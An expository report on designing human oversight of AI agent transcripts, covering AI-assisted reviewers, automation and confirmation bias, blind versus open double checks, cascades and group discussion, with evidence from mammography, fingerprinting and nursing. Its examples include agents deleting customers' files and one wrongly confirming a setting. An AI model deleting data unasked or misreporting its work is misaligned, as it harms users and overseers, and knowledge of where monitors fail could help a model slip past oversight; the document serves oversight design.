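Suppose the assistant correctly labels 16 of the 20 harmful transcripts and labels the other 4 "safe". Without the assistant, each reviewer independently misses 20% of harmful transcripts. When reviewers see the label from the start, each misses only 5% of the transcripts that the assistant labels harmful, but 60% of those it wrongly labels safe. (These rates are invented.) The average number of harmful transcripts each reviewer misses falls from 4 to 16 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.60 = 3.2, but the average number that both miss rises from 0.8 to 16 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.60² = 1.48.

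The next table also includes advice given afterwards. It uses the rates from Berger and colleagues, who found that reviewers adopt 34% of correct advice that contradicts them and 20% of wrong advice.

| Arrangement | Caught by each reviewer (of 20) | Caught if either flag counts |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 16 | 19.2 |
| Same assistant advises both afterwards | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| Same assistant advises both first | 16.8 | 18.5 |
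| Assistant advises only one reviewer first | 16.8 and 16 | 19.4 |

In the third row, nearly twice as many harmful transcripts get past the pair as without the assistant, because the correlation between the reviewers' misses has risen from 0 to about 0.36. A manager who measured each reviewer separately would conclude that the assistant had improved oversight.

The simplest remedy is to give the assistant to only one of the two reviewers. Another is to keep the assistant's verdict separate from theirs and count a flag from any of the three, which would catch 19.8 harmful transcripts. But if the assistant's false alarm rate were also 5%, false flags would rise from 96 to about 140.

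The example is a calculation rather than an experiment, and it assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent before they share an assistant. Real reviewers already miss many of the same cases, so sharing an assistant reduces their independence less. An assistant that recognises harms both reviewers usually overlook could help them a great deal.

### Several AI advisers

A company could try to reduce its dependence on one assistant by using several. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three or five AI advisers with 348 online workers in two studies. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They were making decisions with AI advice rather than overseeing an AI system.

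Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind. For each case, they answered first, then read each adviser's prediction and explanation, then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models called decision trees, with explanations written by a language model. Every adviser was right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, but they were wrong in different ones.

Three advisers were better than one in two of the tasks. In the income task, final accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%, and in the dating task the median rose from 64% to 68%. In the reoffending task, panel size made no significant difference. Five advisers weren't significantly better than one in any task.

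If the advisers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. The trees were trained on the same data, so their errors probably overlapped and the two extra advisers added less accuracy than this. Participants also found close disagreements hard to use. When a panel of five split three to two, participants' answers were no more accurate after the advice than before.

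Agreement within a panel had a strong effect on whether people followed it. The table shows cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the majority of a three-adviser panel:

| Task | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority: panel unanimous | Same, panel split | Adopted a right majority's answer: panel unanimous | Same, panel split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
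| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A unanimous panel led most participants to overrely on it and give up right answers. One dissenting adviser made them much more likely to keep those answers, but also less likely to accept a correction. With five advisers, a single dissent reduced the rate of switching to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The drop in the income task was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

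Tsuchiya and Baba interpret this partly as social pressure, and some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority. But part of the effect is reasonable, since four advisers against one are weaker evidence than five against none. The researchers also relied on cases where the models happened to disagree instead of assigning dissent at random, and those cases may have been harder. The experiment therefore can't show that adding an artificial dissenter would improve decisions. An artificial dissenter would also make people doubt majorities that were right.

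A further danger is that AI advisers are easy to copy. Tsuchiya and Baba warn of an "artificial majority", in which many agreeing systems influence a person who mistakes their outputs for separate opinions. A company could create one by accident if it ran three assistants on the same underlying model. Its reviewers would see three "safe" labels and feel reassured, although the second and third might add almost no information to the first.

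### Checking an answer after seeing it

Reviewers who distrust an assistant can look for evidence elsewhere, but their existing beliefs may affect how they interpret it. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to seek and favour information that supports an existing belief. In their AAAI conference paper *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied it as a problem for *scalable oversight*, methods for supervising AI systems more capable than the people or models judging them.

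Their main experiment is closer to oversight than most studies on AI advice, because participants had to check an AI system's answers. The 106 participants, all freelancers in the United Kingdom, each worked through 48 questions with two possible answers each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language, so most participants knew little about them.

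Participants first stated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer from an early version of GPT-4, knowing that the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research, they gave their final estimates. Half of them also received a list of research questions that the same model had written to help people check its answer.

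The model answered 75% of the questions correctly. Participants with the research list finished at 73% and those without it at 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have scored slightly higher by accepting every model answer without reading it.

Researching the model's answers made participants more confident in them, even the wrong ones. Many reasoned that the model must be right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. Finding no objection can justify more confidence. Suppose someone is 75% sure of an answer, and a search turns up an objection to 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If the search finds no objection, their confidence should rise to 79%. If it finds one, their confidence should fall to 50%. But their average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to about 71%. In the experiment, confidence in wrong answers rose, which suggests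 that participants overestimated how well their searches would expose a mistake.

The research had some value, since confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. But the model's lists of research questions were weak. When the model got a question wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On questions of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. This fits a simple strategy in which people answer if they know and otherwise accept what the model says.

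Suppose a judge knows the answers to half of the questions and the model is right on 80% of the rest. By accepting the model's answers to the rest, the judge scores 90%, better than either would alone, without finding any of the model's mistakes on those questions. If the questions get harder and the judge knows only 5% of the answers, the score falls to 81% and the judge misses almost all of the model's mistakes. A high joint score therefore doesn't show that someone can supervise a more capable system.

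Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods of scalable oversight on questions with two possible answers, and they say that the failure of these methods reveals little about the promise of the field as a whole. They didn't test multi-round debates between AI systems, and they expect that expert judges, or answers that are easier to check, might give different results. They recommend that researchers compare any new method with simply accepting the model's answers, and test whether it still works when the judge already expects the model to be right.

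### Errors that people and agents notice

A person and an AI system can complement each other if they examine different evidence. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scientist who directed a team of AI agents at an X-ray facility in New York. The agents ran the instrument, analysed the measurements and chose where on the sample to measure next. Over three experiments and more than 50 hours, the researchers kept every message, then used an AI model to trace who had introduced, noticed and fixed each error. Unlike the people in the advice experiments, this scientist oversaw AI agents as part of directing them.

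In one case, the scientist asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart. The lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was correct, but the scientist saw on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The program wasn't applying the setting, so another agent corrected the program. The scientist also noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong kind of crystal structure, and that an agent had fitted orientations to data with no valid peak.

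The agents more often found errors through code, logs and files. They discovered that the scientist had given the wrong data folder in one case and a value that was off by a factor of ten in another. Between 59% and 68% of corrections involved at least two participants in introducing, noticing or fixing the error.

The scientist didn't catch more errors than the agents overall. In the third experiment, 18% of all corrections were the scientist catching errors made by others, and 22% were the lead agent doing so. In the second, the figures were 8% and 25%. The scientist's catches were valuable because they were of a kind that agents can miss, since an agent that reads only the settings file will keep confirming that the setting is correct.

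The division of labour may be particular to this team of one scientist using one agent platform at one instrument. The AI model's tracing was also imperfect, and a human annotator confirmed between 62% and 86% of the sequences checked. More importantly, the records contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they would not show a blind spot that the scientist and the agents shared.

### AI readers in breast screening

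AI systems have been tested as readers on a much larger scale in breast screening, though the task there is to find cancer rather than to oversee AI. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with Google's AI on old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. One centre sent disagreements to arbitration and the other sent every proposed recall. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases again for the study.

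After arbitration, a person with the AI detected 49.2% of cancers and correctly cleared 96.8% of healthy women, compared with 48.0% and 96.5% for two people. This met the researchers' standard for being no worse than two people. The detection rates look low because the total includes cancers found up to 39 months later, many of which the original readers had missed.

The AI found many of these later cancers, but arbitration removed most of them again. The percentages that Warren and colleagues report imply these numbers:

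| Of 371 cancers found after the original screening | Two people | Person and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by at least one reader | 51 | 124 |
| Still recalled after arbitration | 21 | 31 |

In all, arbitrators overruled 93 of the AI's correct recalls and 2,307 of its 3,124 false ones, or about 25 false recalls for each cancer they dismissed.

Some of the 93 dismissals were understandable. The researchers knew where the cancer was for 84 of these women, and for 36 of those 84 the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who examined the marked spot would have found nothing there. A reviewer could similarly dismiss a harmful transcript if an assistant flagged it but pointed to a harmless command.

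Arbitrators also had earlier mammograms, which the AI doesn't use, for about three-quarters of the 93 women. If a suspicious spot hadn't changed in three years, an arbitrator had a good reason to dismiss it. But the arbitrators could see which verdict and marks came from the AI, so distrust of the AI may also have influenced their decisions. Most of them said at the end that they only "somewhat trusted" it.

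Arbitration also used up some of the time that the AI saved. Ordinary readings fell by 46%, after allowing for the women whose images the AI couldn't process, who would still need two human readers. But arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements and by 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, total reading time fell by 36% at the first centre and 44% at the second.

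An AI that replaces a human reader can also miss cancers that the person would have found. In the larger British evaluation, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI raised the number of cancers flagged before arbitration from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. But a person and the AI together failed to flag 40 cancers that two human readers had detected, 35 of them high-risk.

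The alternative is to keep both human readers and add the AI as an extra one. The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, did this in live screening. The AI sent 1,345 cases to senior readers, who recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 extra reviews. The senior readers handled about 90% of the cases at least as fast as a routine reading, and dismissed more than half after looking at earlier mammograms. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent only 896 cases, and 10 of the 11 cancers would still have been found. Quick dismissals save time, but the London results show that some of the dismissed warnings may have been right.

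The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish MASAI trial, which used the AI in a different role. The AI determined how many readers examined each woman's mammograms and also advised those readers. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10, and only those with a score of 10 went to two readers, while the rest went to one. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized trial shows AI-supported mammography improves sensitivity and lowers interval cancer rate*.

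Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results:

| Measure | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

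The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between screenings. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but that amounts to about 82 cancers instead of 93, and the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, which it did, but it didn't establish the reduction in AusDoc's headline. The rise in the share of cancers detected is less likely to be due to chance, and it held for invasive cancers, so it didn't come only from finding very early ones. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%.

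MASAI shows that an arrangement that gives advice first can work well, despite the risk of automation bias. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the highlighting and how much from the scores, because the AI group received both. It also didn't compare advice given first with advice given afterwards or with a separate verdict. A company that copied the design would give most transcripts only one human reading, so a single reviewer would have to catch any harmful transcript with a low score.

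## Whether a second reviewer should see the first verdict

A colleague's verdict can influence a reviewer much as an AI assistant's label can. In a *blind check*, the second reviewer judges a case without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. In an *open check*, the second reviewer knows the verdict, for instance because the transcript viewer displays "passed" beside the colleague's name. In both checks, the reviewers work separately, without discussing the case before deciding.

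A check may be called "independent" whether or not the second reviewer knows the first verdict. ECRI's medication-safety guidance, *Independent double checks*, requires two people to check separately without knowing each other's results. Some breast-screening researchers, however, call a reading independent even when the second reader knows the first reader's opinion.

### Working less and being swayed

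A second reviewer who sees the first verdict may read less carefully, or may read carefully but rely on that verdict to interpret the evidence. Suppose the first reviewer has passed a transcript in which the agent deleted a customer's files. The second reviewer may skim the transcript, expecting to find nothing, and miss the deletion. Or they may read every line, notice the deletion, and decide that the customer must have asked for it, since the first reviewer saw no problem.

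Hiding the first verdict would help a second reviewer who reads carefully, but it might not help one who skims. People can make less effort merely because they know that someone else is doing the same job, as they did in the Berlin experiments on parallel monitoring.

It is often reasonable for a reviewer to be swayed by a colleague's verdict. In the transcript example, about one in four of a reviewer's flags is correct. If the reviewer learns that an equally good colleague, whose errors are independent, has passed the same transcript, the chance that it is harmful falls to about 6%. Someone who decides alone should take that into account. But the company's decision rule already counts the colleague's verdict, so a second reviewer who withdraws a flag because of it is counting that verdict twice.

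How much this matters depends on the rule. The next table assumes that the second reviewer reads as carefully as ever, but abandons their own verdict in a quarter of the cases where it conflicts with the first one. (The quarter is invented.)

| Rule | Caught of 20, blind | False flags, blind | Caught of 20, open | False flags, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either flag counts | 19.2 | 96 | 18.4 | 84 |
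| Arbitration | 17.9 | 7 | 17.4 | 18 |

If a flag from either reviewer stops a task, it makes no difference when the second reviewer copies the first's flag, because the task has already stopped. But when the second reviewer copies a pass on a task they would have flagged, that flag is lost, so the pair stops fewer tasks, both harmful and harmless. If an arbitrator settles disagreements instead, copying turns disagreements into agreements, which the arbitrator never reads. The company then catches slightly fewer harmful transcripts and raises more than twice as many false flags.

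### Checking after someone who rarely errs

In *Sequential Human Redundancy*, Cymek and Manzey (2022) measured effort directly by having two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. Across two experiments, second checkers who couldn't see the first person's results showed no loafing. Those who could see that the first person made almost no mistakes checked less often as time went on. As *Lean back or lean in?* explains, they therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who checked alone. Even so, two people did better than a single checker when the second could see the first's results.

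The drop in effort may come from knowing how little a second check can add. If the first person finds 95 of 100 defects, even a perfect second checker can add only five, and it is hard to tell from the team's result who found what. A blind checker can add just as little but doesn't know that.

The pair's advantage also makes sense because the second person slackens only after the first check is complete. If the first reviewer catches 16 of 20 harmful transcripts and the second's hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, the pair still catches 18.4 on average under the either-flag rule, assuming independent errors. In the parallel-monitoring calculation, where both people loafed, they caught only 16.8 on average. An open check would lose more of its value if the first reviewer also relaxed, knowing that someone else would look.

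Cymek and Manzey's participants were checking products, not overseeing an AI system. But the result may apply quite well to a person who checks after an AI, since a good AI also builds up a visible record of being right.

Counting checks may also miss some loafing, because people can look without paying attention, as those who worked with the robot in the circuit-board experiment seem to have done.

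### How verdicts given in turn can mislead

With more than two reviewers, showing each one the earlier verdicts can cause errors even if everyone works hard and reasons correctly. In an *information cascade*, people decide one after another, and from some point on, each has good reason to copy the earlier decisions instead of following their own evidence. Science of Intelligence's *Project 26* gives vaccination, buying stocks and crossing streets as everyday examples.

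Suppose a transcript is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and each reviewer's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others. The reviewers give verdicts in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. The first reviewer follows their own evidence. If the second reviewer's evidence conflicts with the first verdict, the two are equally strong and cancel out, and we assume the second reviewer follows their own evidence.

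Now suppose the first two reviewers both say "harmless". Each verdict multiplies the odds of harmless by 0.7/0.3, so together they make harmless (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 times as likely as harmful. If the third reviewer's evidence points to harm, it divides those odds by 0.7/0.3, which still leaves 2.3 to 1 in favour of harmless. The third reviewer should therefore say "harmless" whatever they have found. The fourth reviewer learns nothing from that verdict and faces the same choice, as does everyone after them.

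The first two are both right with probability 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. With probability 0.42 they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two start afresh. If w is the probability that the sequence eventually settles on the wrong answer, then

w = 0.09 + 0.42w, so w = 0.09 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

The alternative is for everyone to judge blind and for the majority to decide:

| Reviewers | Last verdict wrong, given in turn | Majority wrong, judged blind |
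|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 16.3% |
| 11 | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| No limit | 15.5% | 0% |

With three reviewers, both methods give the same result. If the first two agree, they form the majority, and if they disagree, the third reviewer's evidence decides. Beyond three reviewers, most people added to an open sequence contribute nothing, although a manager would see a growing list of agreeing verdicts.

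A cascade can start with the second reviewer if the first one is more reliable. Suppose a senior reviewer's evidence is right 80% of the time and a junior's 70%. If the senior goes first, the junior should always agree, because the odds that the senior's evidence is right are 4 to 1, compared with only 2.3 to 1 for the junior's own. If the junior goes first, the senior should always follow their own evidence, and an arbitrator then has two separate verdicts to compare. An organisation that can't hide verdicts can let the less experienced reviewer decide first.

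Real reviewers have stronger evidence in some cases than in others. Someone whose evidence is right 95% of the time has odds of 19 to 1, which is enough to outweigh two colleagues' verdicts. Cascades are therefore a greater danger with ambiguous transcripts than with ones where the harm is obvious to anyone who reads the right line. They are also weaker if each reviewer records how sure they are, since the next reviewer learns more from "probably harmless" than from "harmless".

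### Blind and open reading of mammograms

The best direct comparison comes from breast screening in the south of the Netherlands. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) covers 87,487 mammograms taken between July 2009 and July 2011. The programme alternated monthly between blind and open second readings, and it referred a woman for further tests if either reader wanted to.

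| Measure | Blind | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44,491 | 42,996 |
| Women referred | 3.3% | 2.8% |
| Women referred who did not have cancer | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 screenings | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 screenings | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 83% | 76% |

Blind reading would lead to 4.4 more referrals and find 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women. That is about five referrals for each additional cancer, which is close to the programme's usual yield. But more healthy women would have tests that turn out to be unnecessary. Cooper and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which blind reading led to about 2.4 more benign needle biopsies per 1,000 screenings.

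The monthly alternation makes this stronger evidence than a comparison between different hospitals. The rise in the number of cancers detected could, on its own, be due to chance, but the rise in the share detected was statistically significant. It is unclear from the study whether open readers looked less carefully or gave way to the first reader. Either would reduce referrals under this rule, because a woman passed by the first reader is referred only if the second reader flags her.

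In the English records that Cooper and colleagues analysed, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman, blind second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and open ones in 33.0%. When the first reader saw nothing suspicious, blind and open second readers were practically equally likely to recall the woman, at about 2.3% for a first screening. English readers therefore seem to have copied recalls but not passes. This is also some evidence against general loafing, since readers who had stopped searching would have recalled fewer of the women whom the first reader had passed.

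These centres sent disagreements to arbitration, so a second reader who copied a recall could send a woman for tests without a third opinion. If second readers in the open group had disagreed with recalls as often as those in the blind group, they would have disputed about 2,200 more of the first readers' 39,407 recalls. After arbitration, the open group had a higher recall rate (4.16% compared with 3.96%), and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer (20.6% compared with 22.1%). Screening detected about 82% of cancers in both groups.

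Open second readers recalled more women than blind ones, 5.18% compared with 4.73%, but found cancer at almost the same rate. These figures don't support the argument that openness helped by drawing the second reader's attention to real cancers the first reader had recalled.

Still, the English comparison is observational, and most centres used only one method. First readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, although they had no earlier verdict to copy. Some of the difference must therefore come from the centres, or from first readers behaving differently when a colleague would see their decision. But six centres that used both methods showed a similar pattern in recalls, so differences between centres are less likely to explain all of it.

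The results from the two countries fit the earlier calculation fairly well. Showing second readers the first verdict lowered both detection and false positives where either reader could refer a woman, and mainly raised false positives where disagreements went to arbitration. But the Dutch result makes sense only if second readers missed or withheld flags after the first reader passed a woman, which the English second readers didn't do. Seniority may explain the difference. English second readers were more accurate than first readers, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that experienced staff read second more often.

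Combining blind reading with arbitration may avoid the Dutch trade-off. When the Dutch researchers had a third reader settle the disagreements retrospectively, blind reading found 6.8 cancers per 1,000 screenings with a 2.2% recall rate, compared with 6.3 and 2.3% for open reading. The third readers knew that no patient depended on their decision, and nobody tested these differences for statistical significance. According to *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management of axillary lymph node*, the southern Dutch programme replaced open reading with blind reading in 2015.

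### The Mayfield fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and shared an image of it with the FBI. The FBI's computer search produced 20 candidates, including Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. One examiner identified the print as his. A second examiner, who knew that verdict, confirmed it, and the head of their unit agreed.

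In April, the Spanish police reported that the print didn't match Mayfield's. The FBI stood by its identification and arrested him on 6 May. A court-appointed fingerprint expert then agreed with the FBI, but that same day the Spanish police announced that they had matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. Mayfield left custody the next day, after two weeks.

Four experts had agreed on a false match, but the last three knew that the FBI's examiner had already declared one, so their judgments were not independent. If they had been, and each expert had a 10% chance of making this mistake, the probability of all four making it would have been 1 in 10,000. In its 2006 review, the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General also found that examiners had reasoned backwards, reading features of Mayfield's clear print into the blurred one from the bag.

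The case is weaker support for blind checks than it seems, because a blind second examiner might have made the same mistake. The two men's prints were unusually similar, and a search through millions of prints is likely to turn up such lookalikes. The two people who must separately confirm a face-recognition match under the EU's AI Act face the same problem when the system searches a large database, because it may show both of them the stranger who most resembles the person sought.

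The FBI also had a dissenting opinion from another police force more than three weeks before the arrest, and discounted it. Blind checks produce more disagreements, but these are useful only if the organisation treats them as a reason to look again.

After the case, the FBI required examiners to record the features of a crime-scene print before they looked at a suspect's, and it introduced blind verification for some of its work. Blind verification can fail if a laboratory sends only identifications for a second opinion, because the second examiner can guess the first verdict from receiving the case. The transcript company would have the same problem if it sent a second reviewer only flagged transcripts, so it would need to include some that the first reviewer had not flagged.

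### Blind checks on a busy ward

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed this practice in an Australian children's hospital. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, reports that the study covered more than 5,100 administrations by 298 nurses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for nearly 70% of them, but the nurses made an independent one in only 1% of administrations. In 93% of checks they shared information as they worked. These checks were no better than single checks at preventing errors or making them less severe.

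The nurses often worked through the check together, so the finding concerns more than whether the second nurse saw the first verdict. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated.

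Independence doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026) reports a randomised simulation in which Westbrook and colleagues planted medication errors for nurses to find. Independent double checks helped experienced nurses but not those with less than five years' experience, and took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. Westbrook reports that nurses in pairs were 10% less likely to detect errors than those checking alone, and attributes this to social loafing. If that figure describes each nurse, a pair could still catch more errors than one nurse alone. The finding also suggests that loafing can occur even when the second reviewer doesn't see the first verdict, contrary to Cymek and Manzey's result.

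Westbrook is campaigning to end mandatory double checks, but other evidence is more favourable to double checking. ECRI cites a test in which a single check caught 54% of wrong vials and a double check caught all of them. For doses miscalculated from the patient's weight, a single check caught 9% and a double check caught 33%. None of these nurses was overseeing an AI system, and matching a vial to a label is easier than working out why an agent deleted a folder. Still, on a ward, a check that is meant to be blind can easily become an open one. Nurses told the researchers that truly independent checks weren't feasible when they were busy.

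### Verdicts and reasons

The best argument for openness is that the first reviewer's reasons can point to evidence the second reviewer might miss. If the first reviewer writes "line 2,300 deletes the customer folder, and I can't find anyone asking for that", the second can check the line instead of taking the note on trust, whereas the verdict "harmful" alone gives them nothing to check.

The value of the first reviewer's note depends on the decision rule. If a flag from either reviewer stops a task, a note on a transcript the first reviewer has already flagged can't help catch it, though it may help someone clear a false alarm. Notes on passed transcripts would be more useful, especially if they recorded what the first reviewer hadn't done. If the first reviewer wrote "I read the commands but not the attached files", the second would know to read the files. They would also be tempted to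 skip the commands, and then only one reviewer would have checked each part.

If both reviewers must flag a task to stop it, the first reviewer's reason can persuade the second to flag a harmful task they would otherwise have passed. Under arbitration, the arbitrator can use the reviewers' reasons while the second reviewer stays blind to the first verdict. An arbitrator who sees only "harmful" and "harmless" has to search the whole transcript again and may miss the same line that one reviewer missed. Reasons can mislead an arbitrator too, as the AI's misplaced marks may have done in the London screening study. But an arbitrator sees the reasons only in disputed cases, whereas the second reviewer in an open check sees the first reviewer's reason in every case.

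### Recording a verdict before seeing the other

One compromise is for the second reviewer to record a verdict, then see the first reviewer's verdict and reasons and have a chance to revise. An AI assistant that gives advice after a reviewer's initial verdict follows the same order.

How well the compromise works depends on whether the second reviewer's original or revised verdict counts. Suppose reviewers respond to colleagues as people responded to AI advice in Berger and colleagues' datasets, adopting 34% of the correct verdicts that contradict their own and 20% of the wrong ones. If the revised verdict counts, the either-flag rule catches 18.6 harmful transcripts with 80 false flags, compared with 19.2 and 96 if the original counts. Arbitration catches 17.6 with 15 false flags, compared with 17.9 and 7. Arbitration gets worse on both measures, even though the second reviewer's own accuracy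 improves, because fewer disagreements reach the arbitrator.

The original verdicts should therefore determine which transcripts go to arbitration, and the arbitrator should see any revisions as additional evidence. If a reviewer changes a verdict after a colleague points out line 2,300 of the transcript, the arbitrator can read that line. The arbitrator learns little from a revision the reviewer doesn't explain.

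The order also has a drawback, because reviewers who have committed to a verdict may resist correction, as people did with AI advice. A colleague's specific reason might persuade them more often than AI advice did.

Software has to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, an earlier Dutch study, second readers tried not to look at the first opinion before deciding, but nothing stopped them from looking, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the first opinion had influenced them. The English screening system can replace the first opinion with the word "Entered", though the second reader can change that setting.

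A recorded verdict doesn't ensure a careful reading, because a reviewer could enter "pass" without looking and wait for the colleague's answer. Scoring the original verdict on planted cases would discourage this. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) found that accountability made people spend more time on a routine error-checking task and do it more accurately.

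## Whether reviewers should discuss a case before deciding

Reviewers who decide separately can't combine the facts each of them knows. Suppose an AI agent deleted a folder while tidying a customer's storage. One reviewer knows that the folder held the customer's invoices, but assumes that the nightly backup includes them. The other knows that the backup failed, but thinks the folder was junk. Both pass the transcript, so no arbitrator reads it, and the either-flag rule lets the task through too. If the reviewers had talked for two minutes, they would probably have discovered the harm.

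Psychologists use the term *hidden profile* for a situation in which the facts that decide a case are divided among the members of a group, and each member's share points to the wrong answer. Hidden profiles are the main reason to let reviewers discuss a case, provided they know different things and will mention them.

The main reason for reviewers not to discuss a case before deciding is that they may defer to the colleague who sounds most confident or has the highest rank. This does harm only if confidence and rank are poor guides to who is right.

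Both possibilities show up in the transcript example. Two reviewers with independent errors disagree on about 6.4 harmful transcripts and 93.1 harmless ones. If they settle these by talking and the senior reviewer always prevails, the pair catches 16 harmful transcripts with 49 false flags, exactly what the senior would have achieved alone. Now suppose evidence counts for more than rank, and the person who flagged the transcript wins the argument in 80% of the harmful cases and 20% of the harmless ones. The pair then catches 17.9 with 21 false flags. (Both percentages are invented.)

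### How influence changes a group's estimate

Mathematicians often model discussion as averaging. Each person starts with an estimate, hears the others' and moves to a weighted average of them all:

new estimate of person i = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the current estimates. The weights add up to 1 and measure how much person i trusts each member, including themselves.

Suppose five reviewers estimate how many files an agent deleted. The true number is 100, and their estimates are 95 (reviewer A), 60 (B), 80 (C), 125 (D) and 190 (E). In the first row of the next table, everyone weights all five estimates equally. In the other rows, everyone gives one dominant reviewer's estimate a weight of 60% and each of the other estimates 10%.

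| Dominant member | Group's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 10 |
| A, who said 95 | 102.5 | 2.5 |
| E, who said 190 | 150 | 50 |

All five reviewers end up agreeing in every row, so a manager can't tell from their agreement which of the three discussions took place.

Tian, Wang and Bullo (2022), in *How Social Influence Affects the Wisdom of Crowds in Influence Networks*, worked out when unequal influence helps. They assume that people's first estimates are independent and right on average, though some people's scatter more widely than others'. If person i has a share pᵢ of the total influence and an error variance of σᵢ², the variance of the group's final estimate is

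p₁²σ₁² + p₂²σ₂² + … + pₙ²σₙ²

Influence improves the estimate if this sum is smaller than it would be with equal shares. For five equally accurate people, equal shares give 0.2σ², while one share of 60% and four of 10% give 0.4σ², so the dominated group is only as accurate as 2.5 independent people. For these unequal shares to improve the estimate, the dominant member's error variance would have to be less than 37.5% of each other member's, which means a typical error less than about 61% as large. Ideally, each person's influence is proportional to 1/σᵢ², so a somewhat more accurate reviewer should have somewhat more influence.

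People usually keep part of their original view. If each of the five moves halfway to the group's average, the estimates become 102.5, 85, 95, 117.5 and 150. They are much closer together, but their average is still 110. Exchanging numbers improves the average only if the more accurate members move less than the others. If A stays at 95 while the others move halfway, the average falls to 108.5. If E stays at 190 instead, it rises to 118. Over many rounds, everyone would drift to the estimate of the one person who never moved, so the most stubborn member can determine the outcome of a long discussion.

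### When people see each other's numbers

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested this kind of influence on 144 students in Zurich. The task did not involve overseeing an AI system. The students sat in separate cubicles in sessions of 12 and answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders the police had registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for accurate answers. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing about the others' answers for the remaining two.

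Seeing others' answers made the estimates converge but did not make the group's combined estimate significantly more accurate. The true answer also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, and participants became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group would find 12 people in close and confident agreement, and might wrongly take that as a sign of greater accuracy.

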